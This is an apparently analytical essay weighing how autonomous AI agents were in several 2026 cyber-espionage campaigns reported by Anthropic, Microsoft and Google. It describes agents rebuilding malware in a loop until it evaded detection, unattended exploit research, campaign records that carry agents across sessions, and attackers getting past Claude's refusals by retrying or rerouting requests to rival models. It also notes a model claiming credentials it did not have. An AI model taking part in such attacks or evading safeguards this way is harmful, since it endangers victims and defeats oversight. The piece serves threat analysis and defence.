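*Russia-linked hackers used Claude agents to target Ukraine* (The Insider, 2026) gives the loop as its example of a task that agents performed autonomously. That seems fair, because Anthropic says the agents modified and rebuilt the malware autonomously and were designed to continue until it escaped detection. A person must have set up the loop, but Anthropic doesn't mention anyone approving one version before the agents built the next.

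Anthropic concludes that AI has shifted the burden of this contest back onto defenders, who may now face new versions faster than they can learn to detect them. It qualifies this with "at least in theory", which is warranted because it doesn't say how often the loop ran, how long a rebuild took or how long the new versions stayed undetected.

Some outside evidence comes from the security company ReversingLabs, which received five builds of one malware component within 25 days. Each build had a different hash, a short fingerprint computed from a file's contents. A defender who blocks files by hash needs a new hash after every rebuild, however small the change.

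A programmer could produce five builds in 25 days by hand, though, and ReversingLabs acknowledges that it can't tell from its data whether AI made them. The count also covers only the builds that reached one company, and the agents may have discarded dozens more that failed the check. The finding fits the loop that Anthropic describes but does little to confirm it.

Anthropic's warning about the loop covers only static detection, which recognises malware by what the file looks like. A rebuilt password stealer still has to steal passwords, so a product that watches what programs do has a better chance of catching it. ReversingLabs, which sells security products and so has a commercial interest in the claim, says it identified the malware weeks before Anthropic's report.

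### What people still decided

Anthropic writes that the human "engaged primarily to modify Claude Code skills" when the workflows needed refining. This probably describes only the phishing workflows, because the sentence comes at the end of a passage about phishing. If it covered the whole campaign, it would suggest that the operator seldom took part in an attack. That would be hard to reconcile with Anthropic's other statements that somebody also directed Claude inside victims' networks and chose each target.

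Editing a skill can matter as much as choosing a target, because the change affects every later run of the workflow. Someone who saw only the outgoing emails would miss nearly all of these human decisions.

Anthropic says that a person made each targeting decision, but it is less clear what this means. A person plausibly chose which organisations to target, such as a particular ministry or drone maker. The claim is harder to accept in full for individual targets, because AI built the lists of people to phish. An operator could have checked every name on a list or approved the list as a whole.

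The hotel attacks raise the same problem. The group changed settings at the WiFi companies so that guests' traffic went through its own servers. Guests were affected because they had joined the hotel's WiFi, whether or not an operator had heard of them. The group then combined guest information from the hotels' systems with data from the devices to decide whom to pursue further, and was particularly interested in Ukrainian officials and drone manufacturers. People seem to have chosen whom to pursue after the first data was collected, and Anthropic doesn't say how much AI had already narrowed the list.

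Anthropic cites GTG-20006 as an example of a trend in which people set the targets and reviewed the data the agents stole. This is decent evidence that a person looked at the data, but it doesn't show how much of the hundreds of gigabytes anyone read.

### Microsoft's account of the hotel attacks

On 31 July 2026, six weeks before Anthropic's report, Microsoft's *CaptiveCrunch* (2026) described the same hotel attacks. The name refers to captive portals, the sign-in pages that appear when a guest joins a hotel's WiFi. Microsoft had observed the attacks since early May and attributed them to a group it calls Storm-2945, which it considers part of Midnight Blizzard.

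Anthropic and Microsoft were very likely watching the same people. Both describe redirected hotel traffic, malware disguised as software updates, and device code phishing aimed at Microsoft 365 accounts. A name in Anthropic's list of malware also closely matches the false name under which Microsoft found the group's main malware running on victims' computers.

Microsoft was still investigating how the attackers had got into the hotel networks, but had noticed that many of them shared equipment and management systems, and suspected that the attackers had reached a shared service. That fits well with Anthropic's finding that the group broke into at least three WiFi companies and used stolen administrator credentials there. Anthropic is the main source for the drone kit and the North African identity records, which Microsoft's account doesn't cover.

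Microsoft says the group used AI to support "a significant portion" of the operations and had run AI-augmented phishing since February 2026. Microsoft doesn't say which steps AI carried out or whether anyone approved them. "Support" could mean anything from help with code to an agent that runs the attack. The Insider paraphrases Microsoft's statement as saying that AI helped conduct the operations, which sounds like a more direct role.

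Microsoft's most specific evidence about AI use comes from one of the group's password stealers. Full comments in the code explained each choice, including how it avoided particular Microsoft detections. Microsoft concluded from the comments and the consistent style that the author might have used AI to write it. That fits a group whose agents rewrote malware in response to detections. But people write comments too, and even if AI wrote the code, an operator could have requested every change.

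Other parts of the same account suggest that people did a lot of the work. Microsoft found a control panel through which operators could browse the files on an infected computer, run commands on it or request a screenshot. The panel allowed separate accounts for several operators and showed infected computers on a map, which would be of little use to an agent. The group evidently expected people to work on individual victims' computers, although we can't tell from the panel how often they did.

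The panel also guided operators step by step through building new versions of the main malware, so a new version could come from a person filling in a form or from the rebuilding loop. Microsoft saw the group change this malware rapidly, but the speed alone doesn't show which method it used.

The panel Microsoft describes has a section for managing "agents", which are copies of the malware on victims' computers. The term is common in security and predates AI agents. A reader who took it to mean AI would wrongly conclude that the operators were supervising many models.

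Microsoft's account isn't fully independent either. Microsoft thanks Anthropic and OpenAI for their help with the investigation, so its statement about AI may rest partly on what Anthropic told it. Its observations of hotel networks and infected computers are better corroboration, because Anthropic mainly sees what passes through Claude. These observations confirm that the attacks happened but are much weaker evidence of who decided on each step.

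### The scorecard

| Question | Grade | Where a person came in |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the targets? | Person | Made each targeting decision; AI built lists of phishing targets |
| Who did the reconnaissance? | AI directed step by step or AI given a goal (not stated which) | Not stated |
| Who got in? | AI given a goal (phishing workflows); AI directed step by step (inside networks); AI on a schedule (renewing access) | Revised the skills behind the phishing; directed Claude inside networks |
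| Who took the data? | AI directed step by step (most thefts); AI on a schedule (cloud storage) | Directed the thefts, except for the scheduled copying |
| Who reviewed the results? | AI given a goal (organising the data); person (review) | Reviewed what the agents had taken |
| Who used or sold them? | Not stated | Operators used data on hotel guests to choose further targets |

If the operators chose only the organisation and the machine, "AI given a goal" would be a more accurate grade than "AI directed step by step" for the work inside networks and for most of the thefts. The grade "AI on a schedule" is right only if a model took part in the scheduled jobs.

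The malware-rebuilding loop belongs in the note on preparation, with the grade "AI given a goal", although it continued during the attacks. Anthropic doesn't say how long the loop or any of the scheduled jobs ran unattended. On the last question, the SVR would be the obvious reader of the stolen mail if the attribution is right, but neither Anthropic nor Microsoft traces the data to it.

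## A Chinese-speaking group with agents that worked while its members were away (GTG-10007)

While the members of GTG-10007 were away, their agents looked for unknown flaws in software and gathered public documents. Neither job requires getting into a victim's network. Anthropic says that people took part in the group's break-ins, and there is little evidence that the agents stole data around the clock.

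### Students, and five lines of work

Anthropic describes the group as Chinese-speaking operators who probably live in Changsha, the capital of Hunan province. Two were undergraduates in the school of computer and communication engineering at a university in Hunan. One had interned at Sangfor, a Chinese security company, and was interviewing at another, QiAnXin, for a job in offensive cyber operations.

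Anthropic says that two of the operators were students, but it doesn't say how many others there were or which members ran the research. CyberScoop introduces the case as two undergraduates running an automated "exploit foundry", which may make it sound more striking than it was. The case is poor evidence of what two students can do by themselves.

The group targeted roughly fifty organisations, including companies in seven industries and several government agencies. Anthropic describes three where the group got access or data. Anthropic calls the operation espionage because of what the group collected and whom it studied, but does not name a state agency behind it.

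The members ran five lines of work in parallel with shared tools and servers: breaking into organisations, finding flaws in security products, writing malware, collecting public material, and doing reconnaissance on foreign governments in the Middle East, Europe and Southeast Asia.

### Campaign records that outlast a session

The group routinely had a lead agent divide a job among many subagents that ran at the same time, both for reconnaissance and for work inside networks the group had already entered.

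The group saved records of each campaign so that a new Claude Code session could continue it with everything earlier sessions had found. The records held target lists, stolen credentials, the state of each attack and standing instructions.

The records meant that nobody had to brief the agents again, which removed one reason for a person to be present, but they don't show that nobody was present. If an operator started 60 one-hour sessions over two months (the figures are invented), the campaign would last two months, but no unattended run would last longer than an hour. How long agents work alone depends on what starts the next session. A timer started the sessions that collected public material, but Anthropic doesn't say what started the sessions for most of the other work.

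Saved records can also preserve mistakes. In GTG-1002, Claude claimed to have credentials that didn't work. If an agent writes a claim like that into a campaign record, every later session starts from the assumption that it is true. That may be why GTG-10007's research agents had instructions to require evidence for their findings.

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), published in May, describes a similar setup elsewhere. A suspected China-linked actor attacked a Japanese technology firm and an East Asian cybersecurity platform with agents that kept a lasting record of the systems they had found and used it to choose their next tool. Google concluded that such frameworks can expand the search for weak spots with "minimal human oversight", but that conclusion doesn't cover break-ins or theft.

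GTG-10007's reconnaissance ran continuously. It started from selected industries, looked for systems reachable from the internet, and checked them against known weaknesses. Each round's findings went into the saved records and added targets for the next round.

So the agents did part of the targeting. A person presumably chose the industries, but the agents may have chosen some of the fifty organisations themselves. Or they may mostly have added more machines at organisations already on the list. Either way, being on a list for scanning doesn't mean an organisation lost data.

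### Thirteen agents on a timer

Thirteen AI agents ran on a schedule to find and download military doctrine, official publications, defence reporting and policy documents from websites. Some of this material, including contract postings, came from public US military and government sites. The agents also collected material from social media.

A second set of software summarised and scored what the agents collected, and formatted the results like intelligence reports. The reports then went to a portal for distribution, which suggests that the group expected somebody to read them, though Anthropic doesn't say who.

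Ordinary web crawlers have downloaded public pages on a timer for decades. Using a model to read those pages is newer. A model can read much faster than a person, but it may leave out the only important document.

The evidence that AI did this work is stronger than it is for the Russian group's scheduled theft from victims' cloud storage, because Anthropic explicitly calls the collectors AI agents. But the material they collected was public, so the scheduled work didn't involve breaking in or taking anything its owner had kept private.

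### More than a dozen possible flaws in a month

The agents also continued vulnerability research while the members were away, searching for mistakes in software that an attacker could use. An agent examined a product, formed a hypothesis about where it might be weak, and wrote code to test the hypothesis on a copy of the product in the group's own lab. If the test failed, the agent changed the code and tried again. Working exploits went into the operator's private collection.

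Anthropic reports three results from this programme, which are easy to run together:

- One workflow, which worked continuously on network appliances, produced more than a dozen *possible* zero-days in a single month.
- Research on a major security product, of a kind that organisations install to detect intruders, produced "multiple" unknown flaws that the group validated in its lab.
- The programme also produced working exploits for several families of network and security appliances.

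The figure of more than a dozen counts only possible findings, any of which may turn out to be harmless, impossible to use or already known to the maker. If a quarter of twelve held up (the fraction is also invented), the month's work would have produced three real flaws, which would still be a lot for a small group. Anthropic doesn't say how many held up, or whether any of them led to the working exploits.

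The validated flaws are better evidence, because a test showed that they worked. Anthropic says "the actor" validated them, but the research loop included its own testing, so agents may have run the test with no person involved. No maker of the products has publicly confirmed the flaws, and Anthropic doesn't name the products.

Google's evidence makes the general claim more believable by suggesting that GTG-10007 wasn't alone in handing this kind of research to AI. Google Threat Intelligence Group found a zero-day that criminals planned to use in a mass attack, and has high confidence that AI helped them discover it and turn it into an exploit. Google worked with the software's maker to deal with the flaw. APT45, a North Korean group, sent thousands of repetitive requests to a model to analyse known flaws and check exploits for them. Neither case shows how long agents worked without a person.

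### What a mistake costs

Heelan's *On the Coming Industrialisation of Exploit Generation with LLMs* explains why this kind of research suits unattended agents. Heelan gave agents built on Claude Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 a previously unknown flaw in QuickJS, a small program that runs JavaScript code. The agents wrote more than 40 different exploits for the flaw and solved most of the tasks in under an hour. A run on Opus 4.5 that used its full allowance cost about $30.

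According to Heelan, agents can take over a task if they can search for a solution without help and have a quick, accurate, automatic way to check whether they have found one. Exploit research meets both conditions. The QuickJS test was fairly easy, since the equivalent programs in the main web browsers are at least ten times larger and more complex. But Heelan was "almost certain" that similar agents could produce working exploits for many routers and cameras in under a week, which is close to what GTG-10007 was trying to do with network appliances.

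A break-in is different from work in a lab, where an agent can fail a thousand times and lose only computing time. Part of the search has to take place on the victim's systems, and one mistake in a ministry's network may set off an alarm and end the agent's access for good. If the agent has a 2% chance of such a mistake every hour (an invented figure), its chance of lasting 50 hours is only about 36%.

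Agents can still break in alone. GTG-50020's unsupervised agents exploited live web applications, and *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (Markovic, 2026) describes a framework, reported by Google in November 2026, that exploited flaws without human input. (The makers had already fixed those flaws, but not every user had installed the fix.) A spy who wants to get into one particular ministry has a much better reason to stay at the keyboard than an attacker with a thousand possible victims, who can still succeed if the agents are thrown out of most of them.

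The difference also matters to victims, because an unattended theft has already taken their data by the time it ends. An unattended research run only adds an exploit to a collection. A person or another agent still has to use it, and the product's maker may fix the flaw first.

GTG-10007 also ran a separate workflow that tried to break into the same kinds of appliances at several government organisations around the world. Anthropic calls these "exploitation attempts" and doesn't say whether any succeeded or used the group's new exploits. A human decision separated the research from the attacks if a person had to take each exploit from the collection and choose where to use it, but not if the attack workflow could draw on the collection by itself.

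### Where people took part

Anthropic says the operator was involved mainly in development, in reading what the workflows produced, and during intrusions. Some of those intrusions came from "autonomous exploitation workflows", while others began with weak or stolen passwords or control panels left open to the internet.

The first kind suggests that agents sometimes got in before anyone joined them. A person then took part, though Claude still did much of the work. It mapped the internal network, collected more credentials, gained wider permissions, copied data to the group's servers and moved on to the next machine. Anthropic puts all this under the heading "Hands-on intrusions" and calls Claude an "assistant" there, but neither term shows whether the operator chose each step or mostly watched.

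The group got data or access from three organisations. At an education-technology company, it copied hundreds of megabytes of students' personal data from cloud storage. If each student's record took up one kilobyte (a figure invented for illustration), 300 megabytes would cover 300,000 students. At a retail company, the group reached internal machines and showed that it could change the live systems. It also retrieved citizens' names, phone numbers and home addresses from a government agency in Southeast Asia.

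The last of these is hard to reconcile with another statement in the same account. Anthropic writes that the AI workflows had targets around the world, but that the group concentrated its hands-on efforts "exclusively on domestic China victims". A Southeast Asian government agency is not a victim in China, so it is unclear who took the citizens' records.

A person was probably involved in the theft of citizens' data from a government. For this group, Anthropic's list of operations that ran with no human in the loop includes only the collection agents, which downloaded public contract postings. It would be strange to include those and leave out an unattended theft of citizens' data, which would easily be the most autonomous act in the case.

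More likely, "hands-on" refers to work inside a victim's internal network. The agency may have had a system that returned records to anyone who sent the right request, in which case an operator could have told an agent to collect them without entering the network. Anthropic's wording supports this slightly, since it says the group "compromised" the education company and "gained access" to the retailer, but "targeted" the agency. Or "exclusively" may be too strong.

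Investigators had better evidence in a different case. *Suspected Chinese Operators Use Claude Code and DeepSeek* (2026), an investigation by the security company Hunt.io, drew on files that another group had left exposed on its own server. That group had stolen data from a Thai government system and added test entries to the system, which the investigators took as a sign of hands-on access. The stolen data concerned government employees and included national ID numbers. Nothing published connects this theft to GTG-10007.

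If the statement about China is right, the education company and the retailer were probably Chinese. They would be odd targets for a group whose collection agents served the interests of Chinese intelligence. The members may have had more than one purpose, such as practice or money, but Anthropic doesn't explain the choice.

### The scorecard

The table lists the break-ins and the collection of public material separately, because a single grade for "who took the data" would hide the difference between them.

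| Question | Break-ins | Collection of public material |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the targets? | Person (industries, presumably); AI given a goal (additions to later scans) | Not stated |
| Who did the reconnaissance? | AI given a goal | AI on a schedule |
| Who got in? | AI given a goal (some first break-ins); AI directed step by step or AI given a goal (inside networks, not stated which) | No break-in needed |
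| Who took the data? | AI directed step by step or AI given a goal (education company, not stated which); not stated (Southeast Asian agency) | AI on a schedule |
| Who reviewed the results? | Person (read what the workflows produced) | AI given a goal (summaries and scores); not stated (final reading) |
| Who used or sold them? | Not stated | Not stated |

The first grade for getting in assumes that the exploitation workflows produced break-ins. If they only found openings that an operator then used, "AI directed step by step" would be more accurate. The grade for the education company is based on Anthropic's general description of the group's intrusions, because Anthropic doesn't describe the individual steps of that theft.

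The vulnerability research belongs in the note on preparation, with the grade "AI given a goal". Anthropic says explicitly that both the research and the collection continued while the members were away, which is stronger evidence of unattended work than round-the-clock activity alone. Anthropic doesn't say how long any single unattended run lasted. The closest figure is the month in which one workflow produced its possible zero-days, but people may have stepped in during that time to read the findings or improve the workflow.

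## How far Anthropic's evidence can be checked

Outsiders can confirm that some of the five campaigns took place, but nearly everything published about who made the decisions in them comes from Anthropic. Its records, which nobody else has, cover only part of each campaign, and it has published few of the details readers would need to check its judgement of how autonomous a campaign was.

### What a model provider sees

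A company that runs an AI model on its own servers can see the model's inputs and outputs. For an agent, these include the operator's instructions, every tool call (the model's request to run a command or open a file) and the result, which returns to the model as text. If an agent lists the files on a victim's server, Anthropic can see the list. The company also knows account details such as how the holder pays and which network address they connect from.

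Anthropic has an unusually close view of the attacks because it can read what the attacker asked for, whereas a victim sees only what reached its own machines. Basu (2026) writes in *Anthropic report* that AI labs are becoming "unlikely intelligence agencies".

It is harder to tell from these records whether a person was present. Software writes most of the messages in a multi-agent framework, and an instruction that the operator typed may reach Anthropic in the same form as one that the software generated. Suppose an agent reports a weak server and twelve minutes later receives a message to go ahead. The operator may have read the report and approved, or the framework may have spent those twelve minutes on another victim before reaching the next item in its queue. Typing errors, working hours and changes of mind can help investigators tell the difference, but Anthropic hasn't explained how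 it did so in the five cases.

### What happens out of view

Anthropic can't directly see what an operator does without Claude. An operator who types commands into a victim's server by hand, or phones an employee to get a password, may leave no trace in Anthropic's records, which would make the campaign look more autonomous than it was.

The September report describes a fraud case in which a Chinese app studio used Claude to play more than 4,700 invented people on dating apps. These personas sent roughly 2.36 million messages in two weeks. According to Anthropic, the studio also paid real people to make video calls and follow users on social media, about one for every three AI personas. Judged from the messages alone, the business would look fully automatic.

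Offline planning has the same effect. Anthropic concluded from reused templates that the people behind an influence operation in the Central African Republic had done most of their planning before they sent Claude anything. Hackers can do this too. A spy service may have a target list long before anyone opens Claude, and if someone gives Claude the list as a file, Anthropic may be unable to tell whether an analyst or another AI model wrote it.

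As with GTG-50020, an operator's use of other companies' models can make a campaign look more or less autonomous to Anthropic than it was. In a hypothetical campaign, an operator spends an afternoon giving Claude 60 short instructions for one break-in, and agents built on a rival's model attack 20 other victims overnight. Anthropic would see only the closely directed attack and badly underestimate how autonomous the campaign was. If the models swapped jobs, Anthropic would see 20 unattended attacks and miss the afternoon of human work. If a rival's model acts as the lead agent and writes Claude's instructions, Claude may appear to have an attentive human operator when it has none.

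Attackers in the five campaigns may well have split their work between different AI models, since GTG-50029's subagents checked findings from more than one. Basu describes a similar split in biology, where Claude refused to help with dangerous virus research and the researchers' platform sent the request to a rival model with weaker safeguards. Claude had written much of the code for this rerouting, which is probably how Anthropic knows about it.

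The same platform also used a service with zero data retention, meaning that the provider doesn't keep customers' prompts or the model's answers. An attack run through such a service might be missing from Anthropic's report altogether. Kovacs (2026) reports in *Anthropic Details Response to Security Incidents, Unveils Enterprise Safeguards* that Anthropic has introduced a system that combines zero data retention with automated monitoring for misuse. This may catch more attackers, but if the monitor flags misuse without keeping a transcript, investigators will have little evidence for counting an operator's instructions.

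Anthropic also cannot see much of what happens to stolen data. In the scorecards for the five campaigns, seven of the nine answers on who used or sold the data are "not stated". A campaign looks more automatic than it was if the evidence leaves out human work, such as a ransom negotiation by phone, and less automatic if it leaves out AI work, some of which happens on the user's own computers. For example, Anthropic reports that a consultant used Claude to build a surveillance platform for Mali's state intelligence service, but the finished platform runs on models installed on site, so banning the consultant's account had no effect on it.

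On balance, these gaps probably make the five campaigns look more autonomous than they were. Every campaign must have involved some human work that didn't involve Claude, but there is evidence that attackers used other models in only some of them.

### What outsiders can check

Unlike its November 2025 report, Anthropic's September report gives technical indicators, such as network addresses, for most of the campaigns. In the web version, GTG-10007 appears to be the only campaign without them.

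A company that finds one of these addresses in its logs has good evidence that the attacker was there. It may also learn something about how autonomous the attack was, because logs usually record the time of each action. One person would struggle to keep up 30 hours of activity with no pause longer than a few minutes. Regular waits before each new stage could mean that an operator had to approve it, though slow tasks also cause pauses. But Anthropic doesn't name the victims, so outside researchers don't know whom to ask for logs.

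Anthropic describes victims by type, such as an airline or a maker of drone components. This is enough to judge how serious a theft was and occasionally to match it to another investigation, as with Microsoft's account of the hotel attacks. For most of the other break-ins, a reader could only guess who the victim was.

Anthropic also says in the report who it thinks was responsible. For several influence and surveillance cases, it gives a confidence level, from low to high. It gives no confidence level for any of the five cyber campaigns, and instead uses phrases such as "suspected" and "consistent with public reporting".

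### What Anthropic leaves out

The accounts of the five campaigns contain no transcripts, quoted instructions to Claude, or victims' names. Anthropic has good reasons to leave these out, since transcripts could teach other attackers, and both transcripts and names could expose victims.

Anthropic's reason for giving no count of human inputs is less clear. The number of messages an operator typed, and the longest stretch that agents worked without a message, would help an attacker very little, but they would help readers judge how much the agents did on their own. In the ShinyHunters token theft, for example, "nearly all of the work" would mean something quite different if the operator typed three messages during 34 hours of agent work than if the operator typed three hundred. In the dating case, Anthropic did publish a ratio of AI personas to people, but that ratio counts profiles and doesn't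 show who made the decisions.

The report gives no figure comparable to the 80–90% that Anthropic gave for GTG-1002 in November 2025. Its closest equivalent is the statement that AI enabled a "majority" of the operations through direct execution or orchestration. The cyber part covers six groups in detail, so a majority of those could be as few as four. Anthropic was probably right to drop the percentage, since people interpreted it in so many ways, but it hasn't offered anything more precise.

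The accounts of the five campaigns also don't mention any refusals, though Anthropic often mentions them elsewhere in the report. For example, Claude turned down nine out of ten openly malicious requests from one Iranian hacker. A refusal can stop an agent until a person rewords the task, so frequent refusals would mean the operators were busier than they seem. The agents could run for longer if Claude almost never refused, but that would also mean its safeguards worked badly.

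One of Anthropic's own summaries also goes slightly beyond its evidence. At the end of the cyber part, Anthropic mentions breaches "completed in two to three hours". In the case it seems to mean, the attack went from a stolen token to full control of a cloud environment in roughly three hours, and the attacker copied data only after that. Anthropic says the other fast break-in took "only hours" and gives no number. The difference is small, but the accounts of the individual cases are a better source for how fast these attacks were.

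### The 832 banned accounts

Anthropic doesn't publish how much cyber misuse it finds in total, and the cyber part of its report has nothing comparable to the search it describes for biology. That search covered 30 days of activity linked to adversarial states' institutions and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

Guru and colleagues' study of 832 banned accounts is the closest thing to a wider sample. Anthropic's automated safeguards and investigators had found the accounts. The team summarised what each account had done and matched the methods in the summaries to MITRE's catalogue, which produced 13,873 observations.

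The team also gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100 by adding up points for the user's threat profile, the model's contribution and the actual or potential impact. The share of accounts at medium risk or above rose from about 33% in the first half of the year to about 56% in the second half. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the rise. It could also explain part of the shift towards work on live targets.

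Even if the rise in scores is real, it doesn't measure autonomy. An account can score higher because its user picked a more important victim, with no change in how much the model did alone.

The same caution applies to the finding that 80% of the users misused Claude Code. Most users were preparing tools, and someone can have Claude Code write malicious software without ever connecting it to a victim's network, so the finding doesn't show that agents ran most of these attacks. Accounts that used only the chat interface had about the same risk scores as those that used only agentic coding tools.

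Guru and colleagues argue that scaffolding that lets a model carry out one attack stage after another will increasingly set the most dangerous attackers apart. Their main evidence is GTG-1002, a campaign that had the maximum risk score but used an ordinary number of techniques. One campaign can't show how common such orchestration is, and they don't report how many of the 832 accounts ran several stages without a human operator.

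The 54 users who had a model help them move through a victim's network make up 6.5% of the sample. Without the total number of accounts Anthropic banned for cyber misuse that year, readers can't calculate what share of all those accounts did this. If the total were 5,000 (an invented figure) and no accounts outside the sample did this, the share would be about 1%.

The sample may also leave out some of the most autonomous attacks. It consists of accounts that Anthropic banned for misuse, but GTG-50029 ran on keys stolen from legitimate customers. Anthropic would presumably replace a stolen key without banning the customer's account, so a campaign like this might not appear in the sample.

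Verizon, the American telecoms company, included some of the results in its annual report on data breaches, but the data still came from Anthropic.

### How experts received the report

Martin writes that security experts largely applauded the September report, but points out that it lacks broader figures on the scale of misuse. Martin compares it favourably with similar reporting from OpenAI because Anthropic analyses several campaigns in depth and includes indicators that defenders can use.

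Martin quotes one expert, David Agranovich, a former Russia director at the US National Security Council who founded Meta's threat-disruption team and now works on adversarial security at Google. Agranovich agrees that AI is giving capabilities once reserved for states to people who could never have built them. This supports Anthropic's claim about skill, but it doesn't directly support the claim that agents worked for hours or days with little supervision, which Agranovich had no obvious way to check.

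Google's threat analysts had reached a similar view the day before. They found that criminals and state-backed groups increasingly use AI to automate and scale their attacks (Townsend, 2026, *AI Is Giving Lesser-Resourced Attackers Nation-State-Level Reach, Google Warns*). Google has its own evidence, so its finding supports the general trend, but it doesn't confirm Anthropic's account of any of the five campaigns. CyberScoop repeated Anthropic's claims about autonomy without quoting an outside expert.

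No prominent researcher seems to have disputed those claims in September the way several did in 2025. Experts may find them more believable now that other companies have reported similar attacks. But the lack of open disagreement is weak evidence for the claims, because someone who doubts that agents did "nearly all of the work" has no transcript or count to argue from.

The older reasons for caution still apply. Anthropic sells Claude, so an account of Claude doing the work of a team of hackers also advertises Claude's abilities. The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* reports that in 2024 the company's security chief had to back down from bold claims about a Claude model's ability to find security flaws. Anthropic also uses the biology cases to argue for two policies it wants, keeping data and verifying users.

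Anthropic says it published the report because it has a responsibility to disclose misuse, and because it hopes to help other developers recognise the same patterns and give governments a clearer view of new threats. Some of what it published is embarrassing. In one Chinese surveillance case, Claude refused a request but complied when the user tried again, and in another it complied over many sessions. Anthropic also volunteered that people are still heavily involved in choosing targets, which makes its claims about autonomy less dramatic. Its commercial interest justifies asking for counts and an outside review of the records, but is weak evidence that it made anything up.

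Too much suspicion could also discourage companies from disclosing attacks. Agranovich warned that some press coverage would blame Claude without mentioning that the public knows about these attacks only because Anthropic investigated them. Agranovich argues that companies will stop sharing such findings if they have no incentive or duty to do so.

### What Anthropic did, and how long it took

Anthropic says little about its response in its accounts of the individual campaigns. It banned the accounts of the suspected ShinyHunters affiliates, added measures to detect the same people again, and worked with authorities, other companies and victims to deal with the damage. It also banned GTG-10007's accounts and added monitoring. For the other three campaigns, it offers little beyond the general statement covering every case in the report. It mentions contacting victims only in the ShinyHunters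 case, though it may have contacted them in others.

Some of the wider changes came before the report. In June 2026, Guru and colleagues wrote that Anthropic's most capable models now blocked requests for ransomware, mass data theft and the like as they came in. The company was also developing ways to detect agents that carry out many attack steps by themselves. Neither source says how much of this protected the models the five groups used.

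Anthropic banned the virus-research platform's accounts in May 2026, but the platform's operator was back within days. Anthropic doesn't say whether any of the five groups returned.

A ShinyHunters affiliate used one victim's key for about three weeks, and GTG-50029 used stolen keys for a month. These periods are the best clues to how quickly Anthropic detects such attacks. GTG-50020 attacked about thirty AI companies in four days. At that pace, an attacker could hit nearly 160 targets in three weeks.

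Anthropic doesn't say when it first noticed either attacker or why the activity ended, so these periods may not show how long detection took. Anthropic may have needed that long to notice, since an attacker's requests are hard to tell apart from those of the key's owner. But its investigators may have watched for a while to learn who was behind the activity, or the owner may have cancelled the key. Late detection needn't weaken the evidence on autonomy, because investigators can read the stored records afterward, if Anthropic kept them.

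Automated detection can fail for much longer than a month. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (rud.is, 2026) describes Anthropic's disclosure of a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in a classifier, a program that screens requests. That classifier dealt with chemical and biological misuse, so the gap isn't direct evidence about cyberattacks.

Anthropic can describe only the campaigns it found, and its detection methods may affect how autonomous attacks appear. An operator who sends a few careful requests a day could be harder to notice than one who runs thirty agents all night. If so, closely directed attacks were underrepresented among the campaigns Anthropic found, even before it picked the most notable ones for the report. The bias could also run the other way, since Guru and colleagues found that the highest-risk attackers often don't stand out by the number or type of techniques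 they use.

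## What other investigators found in attacks run by AI agents

In autumn 2026, Google, Microsoft and two smaller security companies published investigations of four campaigns in which attackers used AI agents. They examined the attackers' servers, break-ins at victims, or activity on their own platforms, so they could see things that never pass through Claude. Their findings support Anthropic's claim that agents can find weak systems, break in and collect credentials with little supervision. But in two of the campaigns nobody seems to have picked the victims one by one, whereas Anthropic says that people are still heavily involved in choosing targets.

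### What an attacker's own server can show

Attackers sometimes leave a server open to the internet by mistake. An investigator who finds it may get the stolen data, along with the operator's instructions and the agents' session logs for every AI model the operator used there.

Check Point Research describes an attack on Mexican government agencies that began in December 2025. Researchers reconstructed it from servers the attacker controlled. A single operator had broken into nine agencies by mid-February. The recovered record contains 1,088 prompts from the attacker, which led AI to run 5,317 commands in 34 sessions.

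That is about five commands per prompt and 32 prompts per session, so the operator was busy. Yet if each prompt and each command counts as one action, AI carried out 83% of the actions, which is within the 80–90% that Anthropic gave for GTG-1002. Anthropic may have counted differently. Still, a share above 80% is clearly compatible with an operator who gives a new instruction every few commands. (The average may also hide some long runs, since one prompt could have led to hundreds of commands and many others to none.)

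These sources are also skewed. Investigators who search exposed servers find attackers who are careless with their files, and breach investigators see only the victims who noticed something and called for help. All four companies sell security products or services, so they, like Anthropic, have a commercial interest in what they publish.

### Thousands of credentials in under six hours

Google Threat Intelligence Group published this case on 8 September 2026, but CyberInsider dates the intrusion to the second quarter of the year. SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026) reports that Mandiant, Google's security firm, traced it to a suspected financially motivated actor. The actor first broke into an organisation's cloud infrastructure, then built a multi-agent framework from an AI coding chatbot, a prompt and a set of instructions for the agents. Neither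 article names the chatbot.

The agents followed playbooks that the actor had ready, scanning for weak systems and collecting thousands of other organisations' credentials from them. If the total was 3,000 (an invented figure), the agents took about one credential every seven seconds, too fast for anyone to have approved each theft.

Conventional scripts can work at that speed too. The agents were probably more useful for handling errors as they came up. A script usually stops at an error it wasn't written to handle until someone repairs it, so agents that can make the repair themselves remove one reason for a person to be there. SiliconANGLE writes that the troubleshooting ran without an operator. CyberInsider says only that it didn't need "continuous human input", which would allow for an operator who checked in occasionally.

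The sources also differ on what took six hours. SiliconANGLE and The Hacker News' *Autonomous AI Agents Compromise Thousands of Credentials in Under Six Hours* (2026) apply the figure to the theft of the credentials. CyberInsider writes that the actor built and launched the whole operation in that time. CyberInsider's version would be more striking, because Klein had called building the framework the hardest part of GTG-1002's campaign a year earlier. Even in that version, some of the preparation must have come before the six hours, since the playbooks already existed.

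Some attackers still fail to build a working framework. Google watched a China-linked espionage group use Google's Gemini model to design one that would carry out the early stages of a break-in by itself. The group never got it working, and Google disabled the assets the group was using.

A person, or at least something other than these agents, carried out the first break-in, because the framework didn't exist yet. The actor also decided what the agents should look for. Neither article describes what happened to the credentials afterwards.

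SiliconANGLE and CyberInsider differ on a caveat in Google's September findings. SiliconANGLE reports that Google had seen no fully autonomous attack pipelines used against real targets, while CyberInsider reports that it had seen none that both discovered and exploited zero-days from end to end. SiliconANGLE's version is hard to reconcile with the Hugging Face breach in July or the framework Google described in November. CyberInsider's version is consistent with both, as far as anyone has reported, because the November framework used known flaws. Google Threat Intelligence Group titled its November update "Agentic Threat Activity Crosses a Significant Threshold", so the September caveat is not a reliable guide to Google's current view.

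### Agents that searched public code for secrets

An application that works inside a company's Microsoft 365 account often proves its identity with a secret that works much like a password. Developers sometimes accidentally publish these secrets with their code. Microsoft's *Threat actors use agentic AI tooling to find and abuse exposed secrets* (5 November 2026) describes attackers who used the ARTEX framework to search GitHub for them. The attackers' agents then used the applications to act inside the affected organisations.

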